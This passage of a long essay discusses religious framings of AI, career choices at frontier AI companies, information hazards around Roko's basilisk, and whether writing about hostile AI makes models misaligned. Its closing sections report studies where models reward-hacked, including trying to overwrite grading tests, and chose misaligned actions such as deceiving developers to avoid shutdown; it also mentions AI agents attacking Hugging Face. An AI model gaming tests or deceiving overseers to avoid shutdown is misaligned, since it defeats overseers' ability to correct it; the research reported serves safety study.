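A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true. Robert Oppenheimer named the first test of an atomic bomb Trinity, apparently with John Donne's religious poems in mind, and the test succeeded. Calling a view religious also can't show which side is right about AI, because the charge fits both sides equally well. In June 2023, a few months before his manifesto, Andreessen wrote that people who worry about AI risk had all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult, and critics now say something similar about him.

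Van Geuns thinks the talk of an intelligence age is a secular religion, but she doesn't think this refutes it. She has little patience with scholars who try to rescue believers from a delusion. For her, the label helps researchers decide what to study, namely the moments when people describe one age giving way to the next. She reads Torres's own history this way. Torres grew up with evangelical ideas about the end of the world, moved to the New Atheism and then to hopes for AI, and became a self-described "ardent apostate" from those hopes.

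Many safety advocates reply that they want to prevent an ending, not hasten one. This is a good reply to a literal use of Voegelin's phrase, which described people who try to bring about a final perfect state. A campaigner who wants governments to ban superintelligence is trying to keep ordinary history going. Gilman too quickly attributes the same "historical logic" to her and to a builder who promises immortality, although he is right that both may think they live at a decisive point in history.

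The reply works less well for people who warn about superintelligence while building it, and some who now only warn about it could not have given that reply in the past. When Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to bring superintelligence about sooner. The charge of immanentizing the eschaton fits that goal much better than his current view that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

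Some people who build AI reject the religious framing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei said he was often put off by people who talk as if their mission were to lead humanity to salvation like prophets. He thought it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticized pessimists on the same grounds and warned against thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way.

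Critics can still find material in the first essay. Amodei wrote there that democracy and Enlightenment values were "where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get people there more quickly. This is close to the claim Voegelin objected to, that history itself has a direction. But Amodei called it a statistical tendency, not a certainty, and he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace or democracy by its nature, so people would have to work for that outcome. These qualifications are inconsistent with belief in a guaranteed end of history. Amodei closes the essay by calling its vision a thing of "transcendent beauty", which suggests that religious language is hard to avoid even for someone who distrusts it.

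Voegelin might have answered that people who hold such a belief don't recognize it in themselves. That may be true, but if Amodei's religious phrases and his denials both count as evidence of a hidden faith, nothing he could write would count against it.

### False beliefs, bad reasons and harm

People who call AI work a religion may mean that the beliefs behind it are false, that people hold them for bad reasons, or that they give people an excuse to do harm. Critics often shift between these claims, but people can hold a true belief for bad reasons, and it can lead them to do terrible things.

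Whether the beliefs are false depends on evidence about machines and bodies, and the answer will differ between beliefs. METR's measurements help show whether AI is speeding up AI research, and clinical trials will help show whether AI lengthens lives. Becker's objections from physics and biology are relevant to whether the beliefs are true, but Geraci's parallels are not.

People have predicted a perfect society many times and it has never arrived, so a forecaster's conviction is poor evidence that one is coming now. The record of failed prophecies is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. In both cases, past failures are not a reason to dismiss measurements.

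The critics suggest several bad reasons. Elke Schwarz thinks the story is ultimately about money, because investors will pay more for a company that seems to be building a god. Gilman adds vanity, and Torres adds a need for the meaning that traditional religion used to supply. AI companies plainly have a financial interest in sounding important, but people worried about superintelligence before the money arrived. In 2007 the Singularity Institute lived on a few large donations, and people were unlikely to get rich there. The money theory also doesn't easily explain Google DeepMind's report that it had found no significant speed-up. Schwarz can reply that promises of doom and glory both attract capital. That may be true, but a theory of motives that predicts every kind of statement is hard to test.

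A better test is what believers do when the evidence changes. The Franciscan chronicler Salimbene had followed Joachim's prophecies, but when 1260 passed without a new age, he gave them up and resolved to believe only what he saw. Other followers worked out a new date. The same test distinguishes among people who work on AI. METR's researchers changed their minds several times about what might slow AI research down, which is a good sign. Someone who has expected for twenty years that superintelligence was five years away, and can't say what would persuade her otherwise, is in the position Kelly described. A forecaster's motive affects how much to rely on her word where nobody can check the evidence, though it doesn't settle whether the forecast is true.

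The most serious charge is that the belief licenses harm, and it is also the charge for which the builders' critics have the most support. In defending progress, Blumenberg explained that if history had a final goal, those who claimed to know it could use everyone else as a mere means of reaching it. If progress has no end, no generation can claim that right. By this reasoning, Kelly's protopian has to justify each harm by the particular improvement it brings, while a person who expects the next few years to decide everything can justify almost anything.

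This applies to people who want to prevent an ending as much as to those who want to bring one about, since people could also use the goal of preventing human extinction to excuse great harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gilman that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best available outcome, because nothing less would make governments act. The story is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, expecting a disaster is not the same as allowing one. But it does show how easily people can come to see thousands of deaths as a good outcome when they think enough is at stake.

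Other evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. Altman said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year as long as it was making artificial general intelligence, and Schwarz takes this as a sign of recklessness. But investors chose to give him the money, and plenty of secular businesses have burned through fortunes. She also quotes an invitation to an "Apocalypse Ball" held by Thiel's investment fund in 2024, which suggested that guests who weren't trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough, but this was a joke about a party. Stronger evidence would be a company that hid a bad safety test result, broke a law or overrode the people affected, and justified it by the importance of its mission.

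Roko's AI is an extreme case, because it would torture even generous donors to arrive slightly sooner. Few real proposals are nearly as bad, but they all need the same safeguard, which is that someone outside the project must be able to say no. *Magnifica humanitas* similarly insists on open discussion of the ethical frameworks that companies build into AI, subject to shared standards of justice. An atheist who expects superintelligence within five years could agree with the Pope about that.

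## How beliefs about superintelligence enter career decisions

Someone who expects superintelligence soon can help build it, work on safety inside an AI company or elsewhere, or leave the field. People who share a forecast often choose differently, because the choice also depends on how good or bad they think superintelligence would be and how much they think one person's work changes the outcome. The effect of one person's work is the hardest part to estimate, and much of the disagreement is about it.

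### A job offer in numbers

Suppose that an AI company offers an engineer a job improving the way it trains its models. She makes the following estimates (all the figures are invented):

- There is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in the next ten years.
- If it arrives, there is a 10% chance that it kills all 8 billion people. Otherwise it puts an end to death.
- Another year of preparation would lower that 10% to 8%.
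- Her engineering would bring superintelligence forward by one hour.
- She would also make her team more careful, which would lower the chance of extinction, if superintelligence arrives, by one in two million.

From these figures she can work out how many lives would be lost for each hour of preparation lost. Losing a year of preparation would cause 160 million deaths on average, which is 2% of 8 billion. But about 55 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that came a year sooner and went well would save them. Allowing for the chance that it goes badly, the earlier arrival would save about 50 million lives on average. The net loss is 110 million lives if superintelligence arrives, or 55 million after allowing for the 50% chance that it doesn't. That is about 6,300 lives per hour.

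Her influence on the team is worth

0.5 × 8 billion ÷ 2 million = 2,000 lives

So taking the job would cost about 4,300 lives on average, and she should turn it down.

This assumes that nobody else would do the engineering. In practice the company would probably hire the next candidate, so she has to consider replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. Suppose the next candidate would do part of her engineering but would not make the team any more careful:

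| Share of her engineering the next candidate would do | How far she brings superintelligence forward | Lives saved by joining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | −4,300 |
| 60% | 24 minutes | −520 |
| 90% | 6 minutes | +1,370 |

Joining goes from harmful to helpful when the next candidate would do about 68% of the engineering she would do. She can't measure that percentage, and her figure of one hour is a guess.

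A different estimate of the harm from speeding up can also reverse the answer. If another year of preparation lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, the delay would save 40 million lives on average but lose about 50 million. Bringing superintelligence sooner would then do more good than harm, and she should take the job even if nobody could replace her. People who want to build AI as fast as possible often believe something like this.

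Even when joining does good, another job may do more. If, by the same calculation, she could save 1,600 lives by testing AI systems at an independent organisation, she should take that job even if the next candidate would do 90% of the engineering she would have done.

In this example, her forecast of when superintelligence will arrive does not affect how AI jobs compare with one another, because the 50% multiplies every figure. The forecast does matter when she compares AI work with something unrelated, such as preventing malaria, or decides whether to spend six years training first. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that companies could automate AI research within a few years and that this dramatically changes which careers make sense.

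### Why replaceability is a weak excuse

80,000 Hours advises people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, and it regards advanced AI as probably the most pressing problem. Its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) gave the answer "it's complicated" and drew on three surveys of people the organization considered experts.

The review gives three reasons to be sceptical of the argument that taking a harmful job does no harm because somebody else would have taken it. Companies don't choose perfectly, but the person they hire is probably better at the work than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talented people, so an extra applicant increases the total work they get done. And many people think it is wrong to do harmful work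 oneself even if it would get done anyway, just as a hired killer isn't excused because other killers were available.

Replaceability also depends on what other people decide. If one engineer turns down a job, the company can hire its second choice, but if its hundred best candidates all refuse, it has to settle for someone much weaker or leave the post empty. A public campaign can persuade many engineers at once, even though each may be right that she alone makes little difference. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff.

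The review's rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely. This rules out more than research, because most jobs at these companies, including marketing and attracting investors, help them grow and so speed up progress. Training larger models on more data probably speeds it up most, while adapting finished models to particular uses has a smaller effect.

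80,000 Hours makes exceptions for jobs that directly reduce the danger, such as research on controlling AI or protecting models from theft. Even this work can speed up AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want. The technique also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

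If companies slow down now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could spread through far more hardware at once, leaving people less time to adapt during the most dangerous period. An hour of delay today may therefore be worth less than an hour of delay later, so the engineer's single figure for the harm of speeding up is too simple.

### Resigning and staying in autumn 2026

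Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

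Coxon had a smaller financial stake in Anthropic than most of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

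Two of his former colleagues backed him and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. In a follow-up post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

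Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree little about the danger. But Coxon helped to make models more powerful, the work that 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI development most, while Hubinger looks for ways to make them safe. Both could be right about their own jobs. Coxon's resignation doesn't prove that Hubinger should resign too, because that depends on what effect Hubinger's work has.

Coxon's history shows how much a career decision can depend on one assumption. He read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and worried about the subject for years, but he assumed that governments would slow AI down if they ever had to. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend urged him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous, but he didn't. AI then improved much faster than he had expected, and he came to think that the companies were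 racing with nobody to stop them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the nonprofit that later measured how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He did not expect politicians to restrain companies whose most advanced work they couldn't see, so he set out to make that work visible. His case shows that someone can leave an AI company and keep working on the same problem, and what he learned inside is presumably useful to an outside evaluator.

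By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's complaint matters to anyone considering a safety job, because the job's value depends on whether the company acts on what its safety staff tell it.

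On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, made the broadest appeal in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He told researchers that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with that goal, because the companies mainly want to make the next model easier to release. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He did not condemn people who stay, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public.

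Bengio also told readers that LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, needed people like them. Recruiting readers doesn't make his argument wrong, but joining LawZero has its own risk. It is also developing AI, and an engineer who moves there is betting that its safer design will work and that AI companies will adopt it.

The dispute then turned to whether Anthropic deserved its reputation for caution. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that on 18 November, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. They counted more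 than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Dario Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin in October by listing things Anthropic had done at a cost to itself, such as delaying a model called Mythos, filtering out dangerous biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. He suggests that people judge Anthropic good or inadequate depending on whether they think its approach can solve the problem or falls well short of it. Someone deciding whether to work there needs a view on that question before counting signatures on either side.

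### The case for staying

A safety researcher at an AI company can study models that outsiders have not seen and test safeguards on the systems that need them. She also has more computing power and often stronger colleagues. 80,000 Hours concluded that some of these jobs are probably among the most valuable anywhere, and that a person can reduce risk in one of them even if the company increases it. If everyone who took the danger seriously left, the companies might continue with staff who worried less.

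A leading AI company can also influence its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. This example is weaker now that Anthropic has dropped part of its policy, since rivals could copy that change too. But people still at the company had a chance to argue against the change, unlike those who had already left.

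The case against taking a safety job at an AI company rests partly on doubts about how much one researcher can do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning an AI smarter than humans and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Even if her company makes an important discovery, she may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect little from one safety job. But if one person hardly matters, her contribution to speeding up AI and her resignation hardly matter either. Even if the good and the harm she does are both small, the argument still needs to show that the harm is larger.

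A stronger worry is that the job will change her judgment. Shares in an AI company can make her rich, and companies often reward people for staying longer. Her colleagues may persuade her to worry less without giving her any good reason to. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Bengio says he fooled himself even at a university, where he had little of this pressure, though his is only one case.

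Before accepting a job in AI, a candidate can write down what would make her resign. She can also keep enough savings to do so and stay in touch with people who disagree with her employer. If she can't describe any circumstances in which she would resign, her estimate of the job's value isn't influencing her decision.

80,000 Hours' advice became more urgent in autumn 2026, but it did not tell all AI company staff to leave. A post of 22 October, listed in 80,000 Hours (2026), told them to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay AI's improvement of itself or to keep that process from going wrong, and to move at once if it was not. In November Wiblin wanted staff to object loudly when their companies did wrong, and sometimes to quit and speak out. Objecting from inside and speaking out after quitting require different people, or the same person at different times.

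### If we stop, someone worse continues

Most people who defend building a dangerous technology in order to make it safe rely on the race argument. They say their company is more careful than its rivals, so if it stopped, a less careful one would reach superintelligence first.

Suppose a company believes that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if the company built it first, and a 15% chance if its only rival did. If the company stops, the rival wins and the risk is 15%. If it continues, it has an even chance of winning, so the risk averages 12.5%, plus any risk added because both companies are rushing. Continuing is safer only if rushing adds less than 2.5 percentage points.

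The argument can be sound, but it requires the company's leaders to estimate how much better they are than their competitors and how much their own presence makes everybody rush. They are badly placed to judge either. If the rival's leaders also conclude that they are the better ones, at least one of the two companies is wrong. If the risk would be 12.5% whoever won, continuing would only add the danger of hurrying.

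Bengio rejects the race argument on roughly these grounds. He notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and he thinks that no company and neither of the two leading countries is ready to build it safely. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped justify going ahead. These criticisms challenge the estimates, but neither shows that a rival would behave just as well, and a company that did have a reckless rival would face a real dilemma.

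Gilman calls it a security dilemma, in which two countries arm because each fears the other and both end up less safe. There is some evidence that AI companies behave this way. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. But a company can slow down alone for a while. When OpenAI found in 2026 that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks. Rodriguez adds that the testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

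The same reasoning applies to individual employees. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies must either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. An employee who stays for this reason assumes both that a worse person would replace her and that a worse company would replace her employer in the market.

### What agreed limits would change

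An agreement would make the central premise of the race argument false, because if one company stopped, the other would too. Suppose the two companies could reduce the risk to 5% by slowing down together. In the example above, stopping alone leaves the risk at 15% and racing leaves it above 12.5%, so each company should prefer the agreement, even if it thinks the other is reckless. It only needs to trust the other to keep to the terms, or be able to check that it does.

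Many people in the industry say they want something like this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A 28 July copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 names, including those of 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* gives in Croatian, Coxon wrote that recent incidents had made such agreements between American companies more feasible. One of these incidents was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

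On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but said this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

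His objection is serious, because companies that can get around a limit may start racing again. If one company suspects that another is training a stronger model that happens to score badly on the agreed measure, it is again reasoning about what an unchecked rival might do. The companies also need legal protection, since Benton points out that agreeing to hold back could break competition law. And a pact between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Coxon himself did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race, and he thought preventing one might require expensive measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

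An imperfect agreement could still be worth having. If it covered only the two leading companies and a third was a year behind, the two leaders could spend most of that year on safety without losing their lead. The engineer with the job offer would also do less harm by speeding up development if an agreed limit, rather than the pace of engineering, determined when the next model appeared. Safety work would become more valuable because a company would need it to pass the limit.

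### Whether this is the basilisk again

On the day after Coxon resigned, Albert Burneko argued in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) that people who warn about AI while building it are using the "basic trick" of Roko's Basilisk. He thinks they want everyone to accept AI as inevitable, so that people discuss how to build it and forget to ask whether to. In his view, both the basilisk and the warnings involve treating an imagined future as fixed and then demanding that people adapt to it.

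Like Roko's threat, the race argument works only on people who expect others to build the AI anyway, and each person who gives in for that reason makes the expectation a little more accurate. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and kept working, which is close to Burneko's complaint.

Unlike Roko's Basilisk, the race argument involves no punishment. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the engineers who built it along with those who refused, so helping would not protect an engineer. She takes part because she might make the outcome better for everybody. Her work affects that outcome through ordinary cause and effect, and no future machine has to simulate her or carry out a threat. Outsiders can also check her reasoning against evidence, such as how a rival tests its models and whether a company that paused lost its lead.

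Burneko is also wrong that the insiders overwhelmingly do not want anyone to halt or slow AI development. More than a thousand of them had signed the letter about pacing six weeks before he wrote that. He could fairly answer that signing a letter is easy and that most of them went on building. That answer would accuse them of hypocrisy or weakness, and the basilisk isn't needed to explain either.

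His two examples, Coxon and Hubinger, are not cases of someone taking an AI job because of the basilisk either. Both talked about extinction, and one of them had just quit. Benton, Marks and Bengio write about rivals, money, responsibility and the risk to humanity, not about escaping punishment. Roko himself wanted people not to build the AI he feared. Showing that the basilisk has driven people into the industry would require testimony from at least one such person or from their colleagues.

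### What people do with these beliefs

It is easier to find out what people in AI believe than how much their beliefs change what they do. The July letter is some evidence that wanting a slower pace usually doesn't make people quit, since all 1,134 signed as employees of the companies they wanted to slow down. But signing was voluntary, and the list doesn't include people who had already left or had never applied.

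80,000 Hours says it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving their careers towards work on AI risk. That figure has no comparison group, and some of those people would have moved anyway. They may have done so because they thought the danger was large rather than because they thought it was near.

Some people have described how short timelines affect their private lives. In *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez told listeners that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. She said that she would like to spend it working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but that she couldn't live with herself if she did. This is one person's account, and she works for an organisation that urges people into AI safety, so it is weak evidence of how many others have made such choices.

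Rodriguez was speaking to people who already believe that superintelligence may be a year or two away, and she asked them to change jobs. For many of them, the risk would be fairly small. If someone spends 2027 testing AI systems and finds in 2035 that superintelligence is still far off, she has lost a year in her old profession but learned a skill that people still need. Giving up a degree, spending one's savings or deciding not to have a child is much harder to reverse. Anyone who makes those choices because of a forecast should have much better evidence for it than a job change requires.

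## Rules about discussing dangerous ideas

People who work on AI also have to decide what to say about it in public. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post because he thought reading it might hurt people and couldn't help them. Few would object to that reasoning if the post had explained how to make a lethal virus. It is harder to say what danger an argument about a future AI poses and whether deleting the argument reduces that danger.

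### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that someone will spread it, when the information may cause harm or help somebody cause harm. He named more than 30 types, and five of them bear on Roko's post:

- Commitment hazard: learning something can weaken a person's position. For example, nobody can blackmail a target who doesn't know about the threat.
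- Psychological reaction hazard: information can make people sad or frightened.
- Evocation hazard: a vivid description can trigger states of mind that dry prose would not.
- Attention hazard: pointing to an idea can increase the risk from it, even if the idea is already public.
- Signaling hazard: a topic that attracts crackpots can damage the reputation of serious people who work on it.

Only the commitment hazard requires a threat that could work. The others can hurt people even if no AI would ever punish anyone.

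Roko's argument is probably wrong, but the fact that he made it can still fall under a definition that covers only true information, because learning about the argument can harm a reader who already accepts most of his premises. In Bostrom's example, Bob does whatever a certain scripture tells him, but he doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Learning this true fact would harm Bob because of his other beliefs. Bostrom called this an ideological hazard. He thought that the best response to some hazards of this kind is more information, because the danger comes from incomplete information.

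Bostrom advised that "in many cases, the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. If people need to act, they can often present the material more carefully or put less effort into finding it, without banning anything. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, it became a bestseller. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, so his typology is more useful for noticing a danger than for judging how much it matters.

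### The LessWrong ban as a test

Yudkowsky wanted the ban to spare readers nightmares, avoid giving superintelligences a motive to carry out threats, and keep anybody from finding a version of the argument that worked. The ban probably caused more distress than it prevented, because it drew outsiders' attention to the post while hiding the replies that might have reassured them. It probably wasn't needed to avoid giving superintelligences a motive, since no reader knew enough about a future AI to do that. Nobody seems to have published a version that overcomes the objections, but the ban is unlikely to be the reason, since people discussed the argument freely on other sites throughout.

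Stuart Armstrong's earlier LessWrong posts on similar ideas never became nearly as well known as Roko's, which is weak evidence that the ban made Roko's post famous. The post's combination of torture, nightmares and Elon Musk might have made it famous even without the ban.

People rarely hear about successful suppression, so the failures they know of don't show that it always fails. If moderators remove 100 dangerous posts and five become notorious because somebody protests, an outsider who has heard only of those five will think suppression never works, even though the other 95 disappeared for good. Reddit's moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it on the page. One Reddit forum reportedly removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed.

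The LessWrong case is mostly evidence about what happens when a well-known person angrily deletes a post that people have already read and then bans discussion of it for years. It is little evidence against deleting a post quietly, and even less against never publishing it.

Yudkowsky also overlooked a possible benefit of the post. Roko was objecting to a proposed goal for a superintelligence, and if he had been right, the people designing it would have needed to know. But he could have told them privately, so this is a reason to report such an objection to the designers, though not necessarily to publish it.

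### What moderators and discoverers should do

A moderator should first ask what a reader could do with the post. If it contains usable instructions for causing serious harm, she should remove it quickly and privately tell the author why. The site's public rules can say what kinds of material it removes without describing the particular case. If the only danger is that the post frightens people, she should leave it up, make the best replies easy to find, and perhaps add a warning so anxious readers can skip it. In either case she should let users discuss her decision in general terms. Otherwise outsiders will supply their own explanation, as RationalWiki's editors did.

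Someone who thinks she has found a dangerous idea has more choices, because nobody else has seen it yet. She should start by showing it privately to one or two people who can check it and, if it is real, do something about it. Her own judgment isn't enough, even if it is usually good. If ten people independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

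1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the people she asks find that the idea is already well known or doesn't work, she can usually discuss it like any other.

Yudkowsky's rule was stricter. He thought experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why one fails, because someone else might repair it. This makes sense for a weapon, since explaining a flaw in the design tells its builder what to fix, but much less sense for the basilisk, because people already know about it and the frightened ones need to hear why it fails.

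### The cost of sounding strange

An idea can also hurt the people who discuss it by making them look foolish. Wildeford (2014, then named Peter Hurford), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, argued that others will tolerate only a limited amount of oddness from a person, who should use it on the causes that matter most. Someone who asks her friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. She might do better to choose one of these and otherwise be conventional. Wildeford admitted that his evidence wasn't strong and called for research on how odd people find each belief.

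The basilisk is hard to explain because it combines superintelligence, threats from the future and simulated copies, each of which is hard to explain alone. Critics use it to discredit warnings about AI that don't depend on it. Bostrom pointed out that society can also lose if the best researchers avoid an important subject because crackpots like it. Other researchers may keep working on the subject but rely on unnecessary mathematics, which crackpots find harder to imitate.

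Others reply that strangeness also attracts people who are open to new ideas. A vegan who gives away much of her income may find it easier to interest other vegans in giving, because they already share one unusual belief with her. The amount of strangeness people tolerate isn't fixed, either. They tolerate more from famous people, and a respected academic can make a strange idea easier for others to discuss.

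One of Wildeford's suggestions shows how the advice can go wrong. He thought that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, might leave AI risk to MIRI, and that the charity 80,000 Hours might not talk about it much. If the charity is right to put AI first now, it would have said little about the subject where its advice mattered most had it followed that suggestion. The idea can also be hard on people who already feel odd. In a comment under *You have a set amount of weirdness points*, one reader recalled coming to feel that every strange thing she did "actively made the world worse".

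Someone who wants a government to require safety tests has no reason to mention the basilisk, because the case for those tests doesn't depend on it. But if a charity's plans did depend on bargaining with future AIs, the charity should tell its donors, even if the idea sounded odd.

### Secrecy in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers keep their ideas private because they think the ideas are dangerous. According to *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an EA Forum post from early 2025, people who study s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) have kept many of their most worrying scenarios private. Outsiders can't tell whether this has prevented any harm, or whether the scenarios are plausible.

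AI companies keep secrets too, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's report on its research. Bostrom noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. Anthropic's cuts may slow a dangerous race, but they also protect its lead over its rivals. METR had at least seen the evidence and could tell the public that much of it was missing. Other companies that want to keep safety evidence secret should also have to show it to an outside reviewer who can tell the public when much of it is missing.

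The forum post discussed a newer reason to keep quiet about dangerous ideas. AI companies train models on internet text, so describing how an AI might cause harm could help teach a model to cause it. One reader offered to look into changing the forum's software to show certain posts only to logged-in users.

### Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI hostile

In 2010 Yudkowsky worried that imagining a blackmailing AI in detail could give it a motive to carry out the blackmail. A newer worry is that writing about dangerous AIs could make real ones dangerous, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Language models learn to predict text, and a model that has to act as an AI assistant may fall back on how AIs behave in its training text. If those AIs mostly lie and seize power, the model may do the same. Unlike the 2010 worry, this one needs no unusual decision theory, because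 training text affects a model by ordinary cause and effect.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported an early test at Anthropic in January 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score by violating the intent of a task. The researchers used a model to write one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. After training on the first set, the largest model cheated in 9.1% of its responses to test tasks, up from 4.7%. Training on the second set lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase after the first set, and the researchers did not know why. Further training with methods companies normally use removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but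 some milder ones remained.

Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 44 million words. One writer is unlikely to have such an effect, since that equals nearly 30,000 forum posts of 1,500 words each. *Consider keeping your threat models private* concluded that most discussion could probably stay public. The exceptions were scenarios that nobody had discussed publicly, that were very hard to think of, or that would be especially horrific.

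Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained small models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They removed most of this text for one model. For two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced temptations and chose badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid a shutdown. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

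| Text about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The invented documents covered the same situations as the article scenarios, so some of the drop from 45% to 9% could come from rehearsing those situations. However, good examples helped about as much on the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents. Bad examples made no difference there.

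The advantage also survived further training. When prompted to behave well, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, perhaps because training can more easily correct a fault a model has learned to recognize. The models were far less capable than leading ones, and the test had them choose between two answers rather than act in the world.

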